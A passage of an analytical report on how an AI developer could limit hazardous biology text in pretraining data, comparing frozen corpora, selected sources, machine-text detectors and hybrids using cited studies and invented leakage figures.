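A's work on a frozen corpus carries over to every later model trained on it. If A builds a second filter on different principles and it finds half of what the first one missed, leakage falls to 2,500 and stays there for those models. If biologists recognise a new hazard, A can search the same text for it. The random audit described earlier would take one person six years, or twelve people six months, and its result would still hold for the next model. If A used a new crawl instead, it would have to start again.

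The published estimates of what filtering achieves also fit this case best, since the experiments behind them used fixed text. But A would have to freeze the data for every stage of training, because a frozen pretraining corpus gives little protection if the mid-training data come from recent web text.

### What a model loses when its text is old

Li and colleagues, at Apple and the University of Washington, used 114 monthly Common Crawl releases from May 2013 to July 2024 to measure how much worse models perform when their training text is old. In one comparison, they trained versions of a 3-billion-parameter model with cutoffs about two years apart and tested each on text from after its cutoff. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. The table converts their logarithmic scores into percentages and compares the older models with one whose training text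 ran to July 2024.

| Text from after the model's cutoff | Increase in perplexity |
|---|---|
| Documentation for PyTorch, a machine-learning library | 22% |
| General web pages | 18% |
| Stack Overflow answers on programming | 16% |
| News | 11% |
| Wikipedia facts that had changed | 8% |
| Wikipedia facts that had not changed | 6% |
| Documentation for NumPy, an older numerical library | 2% |
| Answers to mathematics questions | −2% |

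These are averages over models of very different ages, so they don't give the loss for a corpus frozen in 2022. The PyTorch figure includes models whose text dates from before the library existed, and the earlier models also trained on fewer tokens. The order of the subjects is still informative. Old text hurts performance most in software that changes quickly and not at all in mathematics, where the older models did slightly better.

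General ability depends much less on recent text. A model trained only on the May 2013 crawl averaged 48.5 on 22 standard tests, compared with 50.6 for the model trained on text up to July 2024.

A frozen corpus also lacks some information about events before its cutoff, because the web keeps adding pages about past events. Li and colleagues found that models often predicted a given month's Wikipedia facts best after training on crawls from years later. A corpus that ends in 2022 will therefore cover 2022 thinly.

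None of the tests covered recent scientific papers. A biology assistant with no text from after 2022 would by now lack four years of results, including useful ones on vaccines and treatments. It would also lack four years of new dual-use papers, so part of the loss is a benefit to a developer trying to filter out hazardous material.

### How far a fixed stock of text can go

Cleaning greatly shrinks even a very large crawl. The Dolma 3 team started with 252.6 billion documents, kept 38.8 billion after applying simple quality rules, and had 9.7 billion left after removing duplicates. These contain about 8 trillion tokens of English text. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) reports that Alibaba trained Qwen3 8B on 36 trillion tokens. A would need between four and five passes through Dolma 3's web pool to train on that many. A pool that ended in 2022 would be smaller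 and need more passes.

Other developers face the same limit a little later. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) forecast that, if the trends at the time continued, training sets would become as large as the whole stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032. Researchers have therefore studied how much a model gains from training on the same text again.

In 2023, Muennighoff and colleagues gave the standard early answer to how many times a model can usefully train on the same text. According to *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026), they found that about four passes worked almost as well as fresh text, worthwhile gains continued to about 16 passes, and gains ended at 40.

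Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repetition more directly. They trained models on repeated text and found how much fresh text would have given the same prediction error. If U is the number of unique tokens, D the total including repeats, and E the equivalent amount of fresh text, then

value of a repeated token = (E − U) / (D − U)

A value of 1 means that repeats were as good as fresh text, and 0 means that they were worthless. Tokens in a second pass were worth between 0.87 and 1.02. With further passes the average value fell, and it reached one half after about

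2.7 × (D/N)^0.24 passes

where N is the number of parameters. This comes to about five passes at 20 tokens per parameter and ten or eleven at 300. If the half-value point is at five passes, then five passes over 8 trillion tokens are worth as much as 24 trillion fresh ones: the original 8 trillion plus half of the 32 trillion repeats.

The outlook is worse for a developer whose models keep growing while its text stays the same. When Chai and Xiong trained models of several sizes on the same billion tokens, the best number of passes through the text fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. Their fitted curves also predict that, beyond a certain amount of computation, using a larger model or making more passes over a fixed corpus gives worse results.

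That ceiling depends on how the developer trains. Chai and Xiong used only one recipe, and other researchers have found recipes that get more from the same text. One method is stronger weight decay, which shrinks a model's parameters throughout training and so reduces memorisation. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) lowered the error of a 257-million-parameter model from 3.88 to 3.42 with a recipe that used much stronger weight decay. They then added a second training task, predicting text from copies with random words hidden, and estimate that it helped as much as having about 1.3 times as much unique text.

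*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a larger gain. It combined repetition, stronger regularisation, larger models and ensembling (averaging the predictions of several separately trained models), and needed 5.17 times less text than the baseline. The 5.17 figure is for 200 million unique tokens, and the 1.3 figure is for 200 to 400 million. Both amounts are at least 20,000 times smaller than Dolma 3's web pool. The paper predicts that its gain persists with more text, but it is uncertain how much of either gain a large developer would see.

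Repeating the corpus also shows the model each leaked document again. If A repeats the whole corpus equally, hazardous text keeps the same share of the training data. In the biography experiments by Gu and colleagues, that share mattered more than the number of exposures. The share rises if A repeats its best sources more often than the rest, as is usual with curated collections.

### New text from selected sources

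A could instead keep accepting new text, but only from listed sources such as scientific publishers, government agencies, encyclopaedias, news organisations and official software documentation. It would take text from their archives or limit its crawler to their websites. This would exclude the obscure commercial sites and open forums that most model-written text would otherwise come from.

A developer might choose university and government sites for curated text because models have written or edited only about 6 per cent of their pages, but these sites also hold much of the human-written material that a hazard filter has to catch, such as laboratory protocols and papers on pathogens. A journal or repository with no model-written pages can still be among the most hazardous sources in the corpus.

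Invented numbers show both effects. Suppose new text on the open web contains 10,000 human-written hazardous documents and 20,000 model-written ones, and A's filter still catches 95 per cent of the first group and 80 per cent of the second. It misses 500 human-written documents and 4,000 model-written ones. If the selected sources carry half of the human-written documents but only 2 per cent of the model-written ones, the filter misses 250 and 80 respectively. Leakage from new text falls from 4,500 documents to 330, about three-quarters of which are human-written.

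If the selected sources supply only 5 per cent of the new text, though, they contain about one and a half times as many leaked documents per page as the open web. Repeating those sources six times to make up for their small size would further increase the model's exposure to leaked documents.

The Common Pile is an 8-terabyte collection of text from 30 selected sources, including research papers, government documents, old books, software code and question-and-answer sites. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues tested how it affects general ability by training models on equal amounts of text from it and from other collections. The models trained on the Common Pile beat those trained on other openly licensed collections on every benchmark. They also beat models trained on two ordinary web collections on tests of scientific and academic knowledge, but did clearly worse on everyday common sense, probably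 because the Common Pile contains few personal blogs, tutorials and pages about hobbies.

A 7-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens outscored older models of similar size and training budget on more than half of the tests, but Qwen3 8B, trained on 36 times as much text, did better on most. Doubling the training run meant using some sources as many as 16 times.

The team chose its sources by copyright licence, which doesn't guarantee that a person wrote the text. It left out datasets that language models had generated, because their legal status was unclear. But it collected the text in late 2024 and included Stack Exchange answers and GitHub discussions, where users could already paste in a chatbot's reply. A would therefore have to check separately any site that accepts contributions from the public.

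Dolma 3 is much larger, and the models trained on it come closer to strong competitors. On multiple-choice science questions, the Olmo 3 base model with 32 billion parameters scored 74.5, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 of the same size scored 82.2. In mathematics, Olmo 3 scored 61.9 and Qwen 2.5 scored 64.7. But Common Crawl supplied 76 per cent of Dolma 3's training mix, and scientific PDFs supplied less than 14 per cent. The results are therefore evidence of what a fixed, documented corpus can achieve, but not that selected sources can replace the open web.

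### Removing pages that a detector flags

A third option is to keep using the open web but remove pages that a detector flags as probably machine-written. If a third of the pages in a crawl are machine-written, removing every flagged page would lower that share to about 13 per cent, given the English error rates that Visokay and colleagues measured for their main detector.

The detector misses 28 per cent of machine-written English text, so it would leave 5,600 of the 20,000 model-written hazardous documents. The hazard filter would miss a fifth of those, or 1,120, compared with 4,000 without the detector. This assumes the detector and the filter make unrelated mistakes. Short forum answers could easily escape both, since detectors are weakest on short text and a keyword screen needs enough technical terms to flag a document.

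The detector does much worse outside English, where it caught only 36 per cent of machine-written text. The team had no test texts for the languages of more than half the non-English pages in the web sample. The detector wrongly flagged 28.5 per cent of pages that mix English with another language. False alarms also clustered on particular sites, apparently because the detector reacted to page templates, so a filter could remove most of a human-written site.

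A could combine two detectors of different kinds. When the two that Visokay and colleagues used were tested on 1.77 million English and bilingual pages from before 2022, only 0.3 per cent of pages were falsely flagged by both. The detectors' published error rates imply that removing a page only when both flag it would catch about 58 per cent of machine-written English text. Removing a page when either flags it would catch about 87 per cent, but would also remove at least 9 per cent of human-written pages.

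There are better detectors, such as Pangram 4, a commercial one that flagged only 2 of 20,100 pages from before 2022 and caught 71 per cent of the non-English test texts. But its developer charges by the word, and the team could not afford to run it on all five million pages in their sample, let alone a crawl of two billion. The free detector processed about 30 pages a second, so a hundred copies could score Common Crawl's August 2026 release in just over eight days.

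No detector can reliably classify a single page as human-written or not. Bestvater and colleagues ran the free and commercial versions of one company's detector on 62,370 pages, and the two agreed on 96 per cent. Most of the pages were human-written, so the two versions would have agreed on about 90 per cent by chance. The team's measure of agreement beyond chance was 0.61, where 1 is perfect.

A would therefore do better to use a detector inside its hazard filter than on the whole crawl. If a page contains enough suspicious biology terms to reach the classifier, A could lower the hazard threshold for that page when either detector flags it. False alarms would then affect only the small part of the crawl that reaches the classifier.

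Of the four options, using detectors leaves A most dependent on other developers. Much of the machine-written text used to test the detectors came from models from around 2023. When B releases a model that writes differently, A's detector can catch a smaller share of machine-written text even though A has changed nothing, and A will not know until it tests the detector again.

### A frozen core with a small stream of new text

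The last option combines the others. A would keep an old crawl as the core of its corpus and add a small amount of new text for each model. The new text would come from selected sources and pass a detector and a stricter hazard filter. With so little new text, A could score every page of it with a large model, which Chen and colleagues found too expensive for a whole corpus.

For each option, the table uses the invented figures of 100,000 older hazardous documents from the original example, 10,000 new human-written ones and 20,000 new model-written ones. The detector checks only new text, and the hybrid's hazard filter is no stricter than the other options' filters.

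| Training text | Leaks from old text | From new human-written text | From new model-written text | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old text plus the new open web | 5,000 | 500 | 4,000 | 9,500 |
| The same, with a detector | 5,000 | 478 | 1,120 | 6,598 |
| Old text plus selected new sources | 5,000 | 250 | 80 | 5,330 |
| Frozen corpus | 5,000 | 0 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Frozen corpus, filtered a second time | 2,500 | 0 | 0 | 2,500 |
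| Hybrid with a twice-filtered core | 2,500 | 239 | 22 | 2,761 |

In the hybrid, other developers' models account for 22 of 2,761 leaked documents. If those models doubled their hazardous output, A's leakage would rise by less than 1 per cent, compared with 42 per cent for a developer that used the whole new crawl. Nearly all the leakage from new text would come from what scientists and other people publish, which A has to deal with regardless of what B releases.

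Li and colleagues tested a related way of training, though not for safety. They updated a model month by month on text that was half new and half from earlier crawls. On general web pages, this nearly matched retraining from scratch every two years and used 2.6 times less computation. Without the old text, the model forgot much of what it had learned from earlier pages. But on Stack Overflow and PyTorch, adding old text made the results worse.

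A should therefore choose the new text by subject. Software and news change quickly, so a model needs recent text on them, and official documentation and established news sites can supply much of it. A could leave out all new biology text and accept the loss of recent research. That would keep out new model-written biology, except for any that appears in news stories. The same plan would not work for hacking, because new hacking techniques appear in the recent software text that the model needs.

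When A merges old and new text, it must also choose which copy of a duplicated document to keep. The Dolma 3 team kept the most recently crawled copy among near-identical documents. If a site's owner had a chatbot edit a page between crawls, that rule replaces the human original with the edited version. A should keep the oldest copy instead, unless the page has changed for a good reason, as software documentation does.

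### How other developers' text can still get in

A corpus with no model-written web pages does not protect A if A then trains directly on the outputs of another developer's model. A has more reason than most developers to do this, because its stock of text is limited and synthetic text is an obvious way to extend it. Villalobos and colleagues list synthetic text among the ways to keep improving models when human text runs out.

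Developers often add synthetic text in mid-training, after the model has trained on the filtered web corpus. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), on an earlier Allen Institute model, describes a mid-training mix of strictly filtered web pages and specialised data, much of it synthetic, including more than 10 billion tokens of mathematics. The Olmo 3 team saves questions, answers and chat examples for the later stages of base-model training, partly because such data have an unusually large effect on test results. If the same is true of hazardous knowledge, a small synthetic set could undo more of A's filtering than its size suggests.

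The risk depends on what A asks B's unfiltered model to write. Arithmetic problems will contain almost no biology, but a thousand advanced virology exercises may draw on the same pages that A removed. A can limit this risk by generating the text with its own filtered model, which cannot reproduce facts it never learned. A could also have B's model rephrase only passages that A supplies, then run the hazard filter on the results.

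B's answer can also reach A's model through live search. The older A's training text, the more often its model has to look things up, and an unrestricted search tool reads today's web, including the forum page with that answer. If A's model is closed, A could restrict searches to the sources it would accept for training.

### Which developers could adopt each option

A fully frozen corpus suits research groups and non-profit organisations best, because they don't have to sell an up-to-date assistant and a fixed, public corpus makes their experiments easier to repeat. It would also suit specialised models in slow-moving subjects such as mathematics. A closed developer could use a frozen corpus for a general chatbot if it controlled the search tool, but its coding products would be worse.

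Companies that publish weights have the strongest safety reason to freeze their text, because they can't rely on monitoring or controlled search after release. But they also compete largely on coding, where old text is the biggest disadvantage. The hybrid, which adds new text on software but no new text on biology, is more realistic for them. The extra work is modest for a company that already runs its own data pipeline.

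Relying mainly on selected sources is easiest for large companies that can pay publishers for their archives, and for developers of professional tools that need little everyday knowledge. A small company could start from the Common Pile, but it would have to filter the scientific papers carefully and accept a model with less everyday knowledge.

Any developer with its own crawler could add a detector within weeks, and a detector is better than nothing for a developer that can't give up the open web. Detectors help least for developers that mainly serve speakers of languages other than English, who would do better to rely on crawl dates and known sources.
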